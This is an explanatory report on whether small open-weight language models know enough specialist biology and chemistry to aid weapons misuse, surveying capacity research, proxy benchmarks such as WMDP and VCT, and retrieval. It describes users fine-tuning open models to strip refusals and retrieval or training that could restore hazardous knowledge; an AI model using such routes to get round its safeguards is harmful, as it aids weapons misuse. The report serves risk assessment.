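# Specialist knowledge in small open-weight models and the risk of misuse

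## Why might a small open model be less useful for misuse?

Open-weight language models can be downloaded, run offline and modified by anyone. Some fit on a laptop and others need a rack of servers, and the small ones generally hold fewer specialist facts. Some risk assessments have treated this as a reason to think that a small model would be of little use to someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. This reasoning is plausible and matters for deciding how much testing a small model should get before release, but it relies on several separate claims, any of which could be false.

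### Parameters and open weights

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula for predicting the next piece of a text. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers in that formula, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Anything the model retains from its training text is stored in those numbers. Researchers use the term "parametric knowledge" for facts a model can state from its weights, without looking anything up. "Small" here means up to about 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on one consumer or workstation graphics processor.

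The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send their questions there. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), this lets the developer detect and interrupt misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls permanently, because it cannot monitor or delete copies on private machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release.

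Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a downloaded model will still refuse them. But users can undo this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. A cautious assessor therefore has to ask what a model could do for a malicious user if it never refused. Limited knowledge matters here because removing a model's refusals doesn't give it facts it never learned. How much a model could help will differ a great deal from model to model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) illustrates this with the ten most-downloaded open models, whose capabilities and risks vary too much for one verdict to cover them all.

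### Total and active parameters

A model's size is harder to judge than it used to be. An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every prediction. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a routing component sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The total parameter count determines how much the model can store and how much memory it fills, while the active count, the number of parameters used at a time, determines how much computation each piece of text requires. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is small by its active count of about 5 billion, but it has about 117 billion parameters in total, which is far from small.

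A model's total parameter count is a better guide to how many facts it stores than its active parameter count. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on 65 billion tokens (pieces of text) from educational web pages, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, then asked them questions about the world. Models with the same total parameter count scored about the same, even when the mixture-of-experts model had far fewer active parameters. On commonsense and mathematical reasoning, the mixture-of-experts models did worse than dense models of the same total size.

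A counting argument explains the result for facts. If a model must memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of $n$ examples, there are $2^n$ ways to assign the labels. A model with $W$ parameters of $c$ bits each can take at most $2^{cW}$ different forms, so it needs at least $n/c$ parameters to cover every case. Storage must therefore grow in proportion to the number of facts. The experts reduce computation, because the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) later found the same split between memorisation, which improved with more parameters, and reasoning, which depended on active computation and on having enough training data per parameter. The limit of 30 billion therefore refers to total parameters, since a model advertised as having "3 billion active"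 may store far more facts than a dense model of 3 billion.

### What an expert task requires

"Specialist knowledge" covers four things, and a model can have some without the others. The first is published facts, such as the properties of a substance or the result of an experiment. The second is detailed procedure, meaning which steps to take, in what order and under what conditions. Procedures are often public too, though scattered and incomplete. The third is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that skilled workers have and seldom write down. The fourth is reasoning, which a person needs to apply a fact to a new case or work out why an experiment failed.

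Some tacit knowledge can pass through text. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) divides tacit knowledge into somatic knowledge, such as the muscle memory of using a pipette; weak knowledge, meaning protocol adjustments that people could put into words but have not documented well; and communal knowledge, which emerges when people from several specialities pool what they know. According to the paper, AI laboratory assistants might have little effect on the barrier formed by somatic knowledge but could lower the barriers formed by the other two.

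OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one attempt to test for practical know-how, using questions that OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. An outsider could answer some of them only by tracking down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers or by knowing people in the field. Only people who had tried the protocol themselves would know the answers to others. Because the questions are multiple choice, a good score shows that a model can recognise the know-how in words, but not that someone reading its answers could carry out the work.

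Model size affects some of these needs more than others. A small model is most likely to lack rare facts and obscure practical tips, because it had to memorise them during training, although a user who already has a written procedure can paste it into the prompt. Reasoning depends less on total size, and no model of any size can supply hands-on skill.

### Uplift, marginal risk and threat models

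Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the means they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes uplift studies as comparing people who have access to an AI system with a baseline, such as people who have only the internet. Research on real weapons work could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers usually give participants harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

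The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to society relative to a reference point, such as existing technologies or closed models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) built a framework for open models around this idea. The choice of reference point can decide the answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before the public had ChatGPT. A small model released today could give real uplift by that standard and still carry almost no marginal risk if a stronger open model is already available for download. Marginal risk is not enough on its own, though, because small increases can add up. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, warns that a series of releases,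 each only slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level.

Assessments also depend on who the user is assumed to be. The two main threat models are a novice using a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and an expert using one to develop something new. OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" in creating a known threat. Its Critical threshold is enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. Anthropic has similar thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2. It judged that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon, but could not replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel ones.

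Other sources describe the imagined user much more vaguely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers. For weapons risks, Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, refers to someone with only introductory biology experience, and several policies describe no one. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax mostly have not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

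The argument that small models are less useful for misuse applies mainly to novices. An expert already knows many of the facts, or knows which papers to give the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even basic university training in biology may let a user gain more than a novice would, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This matters more with a small model than with a large one, because if the model is often wrong about details, a trained user may catch errors that a beginner would have little way of spotting. Whether AI mostly helps novices or experts is still in dispute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

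### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the reasoning runs:

1. Small models store fewer rare facts than large ones.
2. Misuse in biology and chemistry depends on such facts.
3. Nothing cheap replaces them.
4. So small models add little risk.

The claim about storage has the best theoretical support, since the counting argument applies to any model. But that argument limits only the total a model can hold, so a small model trained heavily on one science might know more of it than a larger generalist. A small model that matched much larger ones on obscure specialist questions, answering from memory, would refute the claim. Even if the claim holds, it could gradually stop mattering, because small models may come to know enough to be useful for misuse while still knowing less than the largest models of their day. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models may reach OpenAI's High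 threshold if progress continues at a similar pace.

The same paper contains the plainest statement of the claim that misuse depends on facts: "Many harmful capabilities come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning." No experiment in the paper tests this claim, so it deserves less weight than a finding. Wallace and colleagues make it while listing their study's limitations, to explain why further training on raw text, including documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might have made their model more dangerous than their own method did. The claim therefore supports the second premise but casts doubt on the third. It also separates knowledge from reasoning too sharply, since synthesizing scattered facts requires some reasoning.

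Two findings would undermine this premise. The first would be that materials, equipment and manual skill are the main constraints on misuse. A large model's extra facts would then matter little too, and the conclusion about small models would hold for a different reason. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used set of multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, argues that knowledge still matters because laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen the physical constraints, some knowledge helps people get past them, and knowledge of worse threats raises the expected harm even while other barriers remain. The second would be that reasoning is the main constraint. If novices did about as well with a small model that reasons well over documents as with a large model that has memorised the facts, the small model's lack of knowledge would not make it much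 less useful for misuse.

The claim that nothing cheap replaces the missing facts seems the most open to challenge. One substitute is retrieval, which gives the model documents or search results to read while it answers. Tse and colleagues note that a model trained without hazardous text can still use such information if retrieval supplies it. Another substitute is further training on specialist text. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, which rules out nearly every novice. But Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can modify a model and republish it, and ordinary users then need only download it. The claim fails if an ordinary search tool or a modest training run closes most of the gap between a small model and a large one. A fair test would have to include questions whose answers appear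 in no document, since search can't supply those answers.

The conclusion that a small open model adds little risk depends on what the model is compared with. If larger open models are already in circulation, a new small one may add little risk even if every premise of the argument is wrong. But small models reach more people. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and skill. A model that runs on one graphics card removes most of that barrier. The most direct evidence against the conclusion would be a controlled trial in which novices with a small model outperformed novices with the internet and the models already available.

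### Why cybersecurity is different

These reasons do not fully apply to hacking, where missing facts seem to matter less. Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-120b on security puzzles, giving it a command line and a web browser, but its scores barely changed. By their count, the model did not try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. In biology, by contrast, browsing was one of the two main sources of improvement. Most of the failures on security puzzles were due to weak general agentic skill, the ability to carry out a long task with tools. The model managed its time badly, used tools incorrectly and gave up too soon on promising approaches. These low scores are now out of date. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model, and AISI found that leading open-weight models, all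 much larger than 30 billion parameters, were only four to seven months behind the closed frontier. But those advances do not show what small models know about biology or chemistry, and AISI cautions against using its cyber results to draw inferences about other capabilities.

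## How much specialist biology and chemistry do small models know?

A small model could lack specialist knowledge because it doesn't have the capacity to store the facts, or because training filled that capacity with something else. Further training can fix only the second problem, since it changes what a model stores but not how much it can store. Measurements of storage capacity suggest that even a small model has enough room for one narrow field.

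### Storage capacity

Researchers measure stored knowledge in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a fact with more possible values takes more bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented biographies for up to 20 million people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer, and trained models only on that text. A birth date had 67,200 possible values, so storing one took about 16 bits, and a model could not infer it from the rest of the biography. After training on each fact about 1,000 times, the models' storage levelled off at around 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and shapes. With only 100 exposures, the figure was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia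 and English-language textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how much each trained model helped to compress those sequences. This measures raw memorisation, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to pick facts out of varied sentences. The models in their main capacity measurements were also tiny, with at most about 7 million parameters, a thousand times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model. A later test of the same kind, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Storage grew roughly in proportion to parameter count in all of these experiments, but the number of bits per parameter evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

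Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that a model's storage capacity is proportional to its number of parameters. They looked for the smallest model that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly, tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. The model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. If that held for full-sized language models, small ones could store far more than 2 bits per parameter.

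The result from Basareh and colleagues probably doesn't carry over directly to specialist knowledge. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, and few specialist facts appear 40,000 times in any model's training data. The parameter count they use for their claim also excludes the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every entity and grew with the dataset. The result therefore doesn't overturn the counting argument, which applies to all of a model's parameters.

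### A worked example

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, supply realistic numbers for a rough calculation. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, and they used a collection of scientific papers on dual-use biology as a harmless stand-in for weapons-related literature. Two passes through the collection came to 305 million tokens, so it contains about 150 million. At 2 bits per parameter, the model's capacity is

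$$6.9\times10^{9}\times 2\ \text{bits} = 1.38\times10^{10}\ \text{bits} \approx 1.7\ \text{GB}.$$

Suppose that each token of specialist text carries 3 bits of information that the model doesn't already have. The collection then needs

$$1.5\times10^{8}\times 3\ \text{bits} = 4.5\times10^{8}\ \text{bits} \approx 56\ \text{MB},$$

or about 3% of the capacity.

The 3 bits are an assumption. The true figure could be lower, because a model can store the facts in a paper without storing its exact wording. The 2 bits come from an idealised experiment in which every fact appeared about 1,000 times. But the conclusion holds even if either number is considerably less favourable. At 1 bit per parameter the collection would fill 6.5% of the model, and at 0.8 bits about 8%. Many people who run models at home compress each parameter to 4 bits to save memory. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, this cut the knowledge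 stored to 0.7 bits per parameter, which would raise the share to about 9%. The collection would fill about 10% of a model with 2.3 billion parameters that stored the full 2 bits in each.

So total capacity does not rule out a small model that knows one narrow field well. If small general-purpose models know little specialist biology, the main reason must be how training divides that capacity among subjects.

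### How training divides the space

Specialist facts appear rarely in a general model's training data, among vast amounts of other text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested the effect by mixing their biographies with "junk" text, at seven junk tokens to each useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than with the same number of exposures and no junk. The difference shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000.

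If the same 20-fold penalty applied to the worked example, storage would fall from 1 bit per parameter to 0.05, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model would have room for only about 43 MB of useful knowledge across all subjects. The biology collection alone needs 56 MB. This extrapolation is crude, since real web text isn't junk and a real model's facts vary enormously in how often they appear. Still, it shows that a fact's frequency in the training data can matter far more than the exact number of bits per parameter.

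In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect can be abrupt. They mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and varied both the size of the model and the share of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only once the share passed 30%. Longer training hardly helped. At a share of 20%, the model scored near zero even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Larger models had lower thresholds.

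In their explanation, training works like packing a bag of fixed size. Each unit of capacity goes wherever it most improves the model's predictions overall, so common words, grammar and widely repeated facts come first, and a rare fact gets space only when nothing more valuable could use it. A large model has capacity left for rare facts after learning the common material, but a small one may not. The percentages don't transfer to real training data, because they depend on how many biographies there are and how often each one appears. But the mechanism implies that a small general model can learn almost nothing of a literature that a larger model learns well from the same data, even though the small model has enough total capacity to hold it.

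Tests of finished models fit this account. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could derive by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the speciality of a minor computer scientist. Li put them to 93 open-weight models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted the score better than the active count did, as Jelassi and colleagues' experiments would suggest. Letting a model reason at length before answering added only 2.3 points on average, and nothing on the most obscure questions.

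Bigger models generally knew more in Li's results, but size made the most difference for facts of middling obscurity. Even the largest open models mostly failed the most obscure questions, so a tenfold increase in size added only about 2 points there, and a small model is at little disadvantage. Some models were also far from the overall trend. Several small Qwen models scored like models a third of their size, while one of Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter models scored like one seven times larger. Li's questions cover general facts, many of them about computer science, so they are only indirect evidence about biology and chemistry.

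### Scores by size in one model family

Comparing models from different developers mixes the effect of size with differences in training data and method. Comparing models within one developer's family reduces this problem but does not remove it. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), from Google DeepMind, gives scores for five open-weight models that cover almost the whole range of sizes considered small.

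| | E2B | E4B | 12B | 26B-A4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters (billions) | 5 | 8 | 12 | 26 | 31 |
| Effective or active parameters (billions) | 2.3 | 4.5 | 12 | 3.8 | 31 |
| MMLU-Pro | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
| MedXpertQA (with images) | 23.5 | 28.7 | 48.7 | 58.1 | 61.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 | 88.3 | 89.2 |
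| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 5.2 | 8.7 | 19.5 |

The two smallest models have more parameters than their names suggest. Google gives their sizes as 2.3 and 4.5 billion "effective" parameters because much of their total is in extra embedding tables. The 26B-A4B model is a mixture of experts.

None of these tests measures knowledge alone. AIME, an American school mathematics competition, is the closest to a test of pure reasoning, since it requires hardly any facts beyond school mathematics. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many university subjects and mainly tests broad textbook knowledge, though many of its questions also require calculation. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and MedXpertQA covers specialist medicine. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that academics wrote to be difficult for leading models. Many are on very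 narrow topics, but the test also includes a lot of hard mathematics.

Among the larger models, scores fall most sharply on Humanity's Last Exam. From the 31B model to the 12B model, the score drops by less than 6 points on GPQA Diamond, but from 19.5 to 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. A loss of rare facts, with reasoning intact, may not fully explain this drop. The 26B-A4B model has 84% of the 31B model's total parameters, so it should be able to store nearly as many facts, yet it scores only 8.7. Part of the gap between these two models must come from something other than storage, perhaps the amount of computation each can use per token.

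On the other tests, the 26B-A4B model scores within about 3 points of the 31B model. It beats the 12B model on all five tests while using less than a third as many parameters per token. Its lead over E4B, which does a similar amount of computation per token, is larger, at 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 29 points on MedXpertQA.

In the table, models down to 12 billion parameters know less than larger ones but reason roughly as well. Below that size, reasoning weakens too. AIME scores fall from 77.5 to 42.5, a steeper drop than on any of the tests that depend more on knowledge. The smallest Gemma models are weak at both, which matters for whether a search tool could make up for what they don't know. These are single scores from models that may differ in more than size, and drops on tests with different ceilings aren't directly comparable, so only the large gaps deserve much weight.

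Textbook science is now common in small models. A 12-billion-parameter model that fits in about 8 GB of memory when compressed answers nearly four in five GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Most of what the tests cover is legitimate science that a graduate student might study, so a good score doesn't show that a model has the narrower knowledge needed to make a weapon.

### What WMDP measures

A public test made of real weapons questions would itself be hazardous, so researchers who want to measure that narrower knowledge use proxy benchmarks, which ask about related knowledge that is harmless or dual-use. The best known is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, developed with subject-matter experts. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%. A smaller part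 covers chemistry, and a larger one covers cybersecurity.

Small models do surprisingly well on the biology questions in WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues measured 67.3% for OLMo-2 7B, an open model from 2024. Human experts score about 60% on WMDP, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Taken at face value, these scores mean that a two-year-old model that runs on a gaming computer has more knowledge of dual-use biology than specialists do.

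The test doesn't support such a strong reading. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer, which takes no knowledge of biology, scores 46%. They also gave three larger models the four options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered the same 405 questions correctly, almost a third of the test. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 54.7%. O'Brien and colleagues' own 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained on unfiltered text, scored 52.8% when it could see the questions.

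They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the 405 questions that models could answer blind, and there OLMo-2 7B falls to 58.3% and their own model to 43.2%. The other shows the model only the question, measures the probability the model assigns to each possible answer, and counts the most probable one as its choice. Chance is still 25% on this version, and OLMo-2 7B scores 42.9% and their own model 36.3%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used small model from Meta, scores 26 points lower on it than on the full test.

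It is hard to say how much of that loss comes from removing guesswork. A model with real knowledge might recognise the only true statement among four without seeing the question, so deleting the 405 questions probably also removes some correct answers that reflect real knowledge. The version without options can also penalise a model that has learned the fact but would phrase it differently. The stricter scores are therefore better treated as a cautious estimate. OLMo-2 7B still scores well above chance on them, so a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model does have some knowledge of dual-use biology, though much less than 67% suggests.

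WMDP has also become too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. AI Frontiers gives a score of about 87% for o1, which OpenAI released in 2024, so newer models have little room to score higher. This matters less for small models, which still score well below the maximum on the two stricter versions. But when a small model scores close to a leading one on the full test, the gap in their knowledge could be larger than the gap in their scores, because the leading model is already near the maximum.

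### The Virology Capabilities Test

WMDP mainly tests theory. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* points out that such exam-style questions miss a large part of successful laboratory work, finding out why an experiment has failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to fill that gap. It has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories, including some that require tacit knowledge. It leaves out overtly hazardous material. A model has to select every correct statement from a list, so guessing or picking the longest answer helps little.

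The questions are hard for people too. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the test, reports that expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they had internet access and answered questions only in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

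Some very large open-weight models have now reached the same range. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, reports scores of 52% on the text-only questions for both its own model, Beam, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 21.1% for experts. Beam has 501 billion parameters, about 17 times the limit for a small model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion. These scores don't measure how a model of 7 or 30 billion parameters would do. SecureBio also runs a public dashboard with results from more than a dozen biology tests and nine companies' models, but it is meant to show how frontier models perform. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* doesn't include VCT or WMDP results.

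VCT scores could drop either modestly or severely at small sizes. Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro score the same, although one has three times as many parameters as the other. On Li's obscure facts, a threefold difference in parameters corresponds to about 8 points on average. Two models are weak evidence, but the tie suggests that VCT scores depend on more than stored facts, probably including reasoning about how an experiment works. If so, a small model that reasons well might score higher than its stored facts would predict. But tacit knowledge rarely appears in training text, so by Gu and colleagues' account small models are the most likely to lack it.

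World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, may be even better than VCT for studying how knowledge varies with model size. Its 96 questions cover advanced knowledge that only a handful of experts have, and models must write out their answers instead of choosing from options. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%. Running a small and a large model from the same family on both tests would show much more directly whether rare biological knowledge disappears as models shrink.

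### Chemistry

There is less evidence on chemistry. GPQA Diamond includes chemistry questions, but the Gemma report gives a single score for all three sciences. WMDP's chemistry part has only about 400 questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked only the biology questions for shortcuts, but the chemistry questions use the same four-option format, so they may well have similar ones.

An academic team built ChemBench, the best-known general chemistry benchmark, from more than 2,700 questions, most of them multiple choice. The team also gave a selection to human chemists, and the best models outscored the best of these chemists on average. But ChemBench covers ordinary chemistry, from organic chemistry to chemical safety, so it works as a test of whether a model has learned the subject and is a much weaker proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Neither ChemBench nor WMDP concentrates on laboratory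 troubleshooting as VCT does. A low ChemBench score would be a fairly good reason to doubt that a small model could help with a difficult synthesis, but a high score would not show that the model had the rare practical details such work depends on.

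## Can a search tool supply what a small model does not know?

Retrieval can add facts to a model's answer that its weights don't hold. If this worked perfectly, a small model with a good library would have access to as much knowledge as a large one. In experiments on harmless scientific questions, retrieval often closes part of the gap between small and large models, but a badly matched library can make a small model perform worse than it would with no library.

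### How retrieval works and where it fails

Retrieval has five steps. The model, or a program around it, writes a query. A search system finds matching documents and picks a few passages for the prompt. The model then reads the passages and combines them into an answer. In the simplest systems, the user's question serves as the query and the search runs once. An agent can write its own queries, look at the results and search again.

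A query has to contain the right terms, which are hard to choose without knowing the field. *PaperSearchQA* (2026), a biomedical test built on 16 million paper abstracts, includes a question about the best drug for oxaliplatin-induced neuropathy. Someone who knows only that chemotherapy can cause numb fingers would first have to find that term. On this test, a model trained to search scored 57.2% on questions that kept the source's wording and 44.9% on questions that another model had paraphrased. *Search2Skill* (2026), which classifies the failures of search agents, describes queries that are too generic, follow a wrong guess or omit the term that distinguishes the possible answers. Sometimes the agent doesn't search because it relies on a vague memory instead.

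Weak models are also bad at recovering from a failed search. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), which tested agents on collections of documents, GPT-4.1 Nano barely changed its query from one attempt to the next, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its queries nearly four times as much. Weaker models mostly failed by giving up or finding the wrong document, while stronger models mostly failed by misreading the right page.

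The search usually works in one of two ways. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search turns the query and every passage into vectors, $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{p}_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It then returns the passages with the highest values of $\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}_i$, and can therefore match "kidney" with "renal". Neither method depends on the size of the model that reads the results, so a small model and a large one that send the same query get the same documents.

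Choosing among those documents is harder. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a library of 380 billion words from web pages, textbooks, papers and forums. On three sets of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.0% without the library and 63.0% with it. The researchers then used the answer key to pick, from 100 retrieved passages, the three that most raised the model's probability of giving the right answer. The average rose to 71.2%, just above the 70.1% that the much larger Llama 3.3 70B scored without the library. No real user has the answer key, and some of those passages may have raised the probability of the right answer without supplying useful information, so 71.2% is an upper bound. Still, the result suggests the search often found useful text that the system then failed to select.

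A small model may not use the right passage even when it is in the prompt. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested models on general-knowledge questions, each with a passage containing the answer. With the passage, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it could not answer from memory. Adding the passage also led it to wrong answers on 42% of the questions it had previously got right. In most of its failures, the output had almost nothing to do with the passage.

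These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey used models from 2024, compressed them to 4 bits per parameter, and required an exact match with the expected answer. More lenient marking would have raised the 14.6% to about 21%. The method also selected passages because they contained the answer's words, which doesn't guarantee that they answered the question. By contrast, the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology texts did well on questions about such texts when the relevant abstract was in the prompt.

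The last step, combining what the search finds, depends most on background knowledge. Scientists write papers for colleagues and leave out what those colleagues already know, so a reader has to notice when a control is missing or a result holds only under certain conditions. According to *SciExplore* (2026), agents that search the scientific literature often miss answers buried in long papers, and when a search stalls they may invent details to make partial evidence seem relevant. Sources can also contradict one another. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues tested models on fusion physics in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) and concluded that a physicist still has to judge whether the retrieved evidence is relevant and consistent.

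### One small model in five studies

Lyu's and Pandey's studies and three others all used Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing them can show how much the library and the questions matter when the model stays the same. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a chemistry library. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (Kelber, Jobst and colleagues, 2026) tested it on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research papers. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) used medical exam questions and four libraries.

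| Study | Questions and library | 8B from memory | 8B with retrieval | 70B from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Five exam benchmarks, broad library | 48.3 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| Zhong and colleagues | Chemistry, chemistry library | 24.4 | 30.7 | 30.2 |
| Kelber and colleagues | PubMedQA, correct abstract supplied | 64.8 | 75.6 | – |
| Kelber and colleagues | PubMedQA, mainly physics and computing library | 64.8 | 45.9 | – |
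| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Medical exams, four libraries | 82.8 | 77.3–80.9 | 86.4 |
| Pandey | General knowledge, small part of Wikipedia | 24.0 | 16.5–17.5 | – |

The model gained between 6 and 11 points in three rows and lost ground in the other three. Much of the difference comes from the libraries. Pandey's held about 2% of English Wikipedia, and on the study's full question set the best search method put the answer among its top five passages only 16% of the time. The model was mostly reading irrelevant text. Kelber and colleagues saw the same effect on PubMedQA, where a library from the wrong field cost the model 19 points. (Their scores with the correct abstract may come from a slightly different set of questions, so that gain is approximate.)

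The medical exams left little room for improvement, because the model already answered more than four-fifths of the questions correctly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval may be more useful for highly specialised facts. They also ran a more controlled test with 100 PubMedQA questions for which the search had found relevant text. With keyword search, the 8B model's score rose from 41% to 58%, and the score of the 70B model from the same family rose from 41% to 66%. After they mixed in 20 unrelated documents, the scores fell to 30% and 26%. Two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, gained nothing from keyword search even without the unrelated documents. In this test, larger size did not protect models from distraction, and model family mattered at least as much as size.

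Retrieval is most effective for questions that a single fact can answer. In an early demonstration, reported in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024), a 1-billion-parameter model with a large library to search matched a 12-billion-parameter model of the same family on trivia questions.

On harder questions, retrieval helps much more with some tasks than with others. In the chemistry study, it brought the 8B model level with the 70B model on average. The gain came from college chemistry questions, where the score rose from 42.9 to 52.2, and from open-ended tasks about molecules and reactions, where it rose from 24.0 to 41.1. On calculation problems the score rose only from 3.3 to 3.6, and on a fourth set it fell slightly. OpenAI's o1 averaged 50.0 without retrieval, far above either Llama model. Zhong and colleagues suggest that smaller models understand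 the retrieved documents less well.

Lyu and colleagues' library closed about a third of the overall gap between the 8B and 70B models, but almost none of it in biology and chemistry on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. With the library, the 8B model stayed at 47.4% in biology and rose from 25.7% to 29.0% in chemistry, while the 70B model scored 78.2% and 50.8% without it. The 70B model was also newer, so size can't explain the whole difference. GPQA's questions are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web, and a model that retrieves the relevant principle still has to reason from it to the answer.

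### Newer models and models trained to search

Developers can train a model to search. In *PaperSearchQA*, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 20.3% from memory, 32.0% with ordinary retrieval and 41.6% after training that rewarded it for reaching correct answers through search. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.7%, 36.5% and 51.0% in the same three conditions. The smaller model with ordinary retrieval therefore beat the larger one working from memory.

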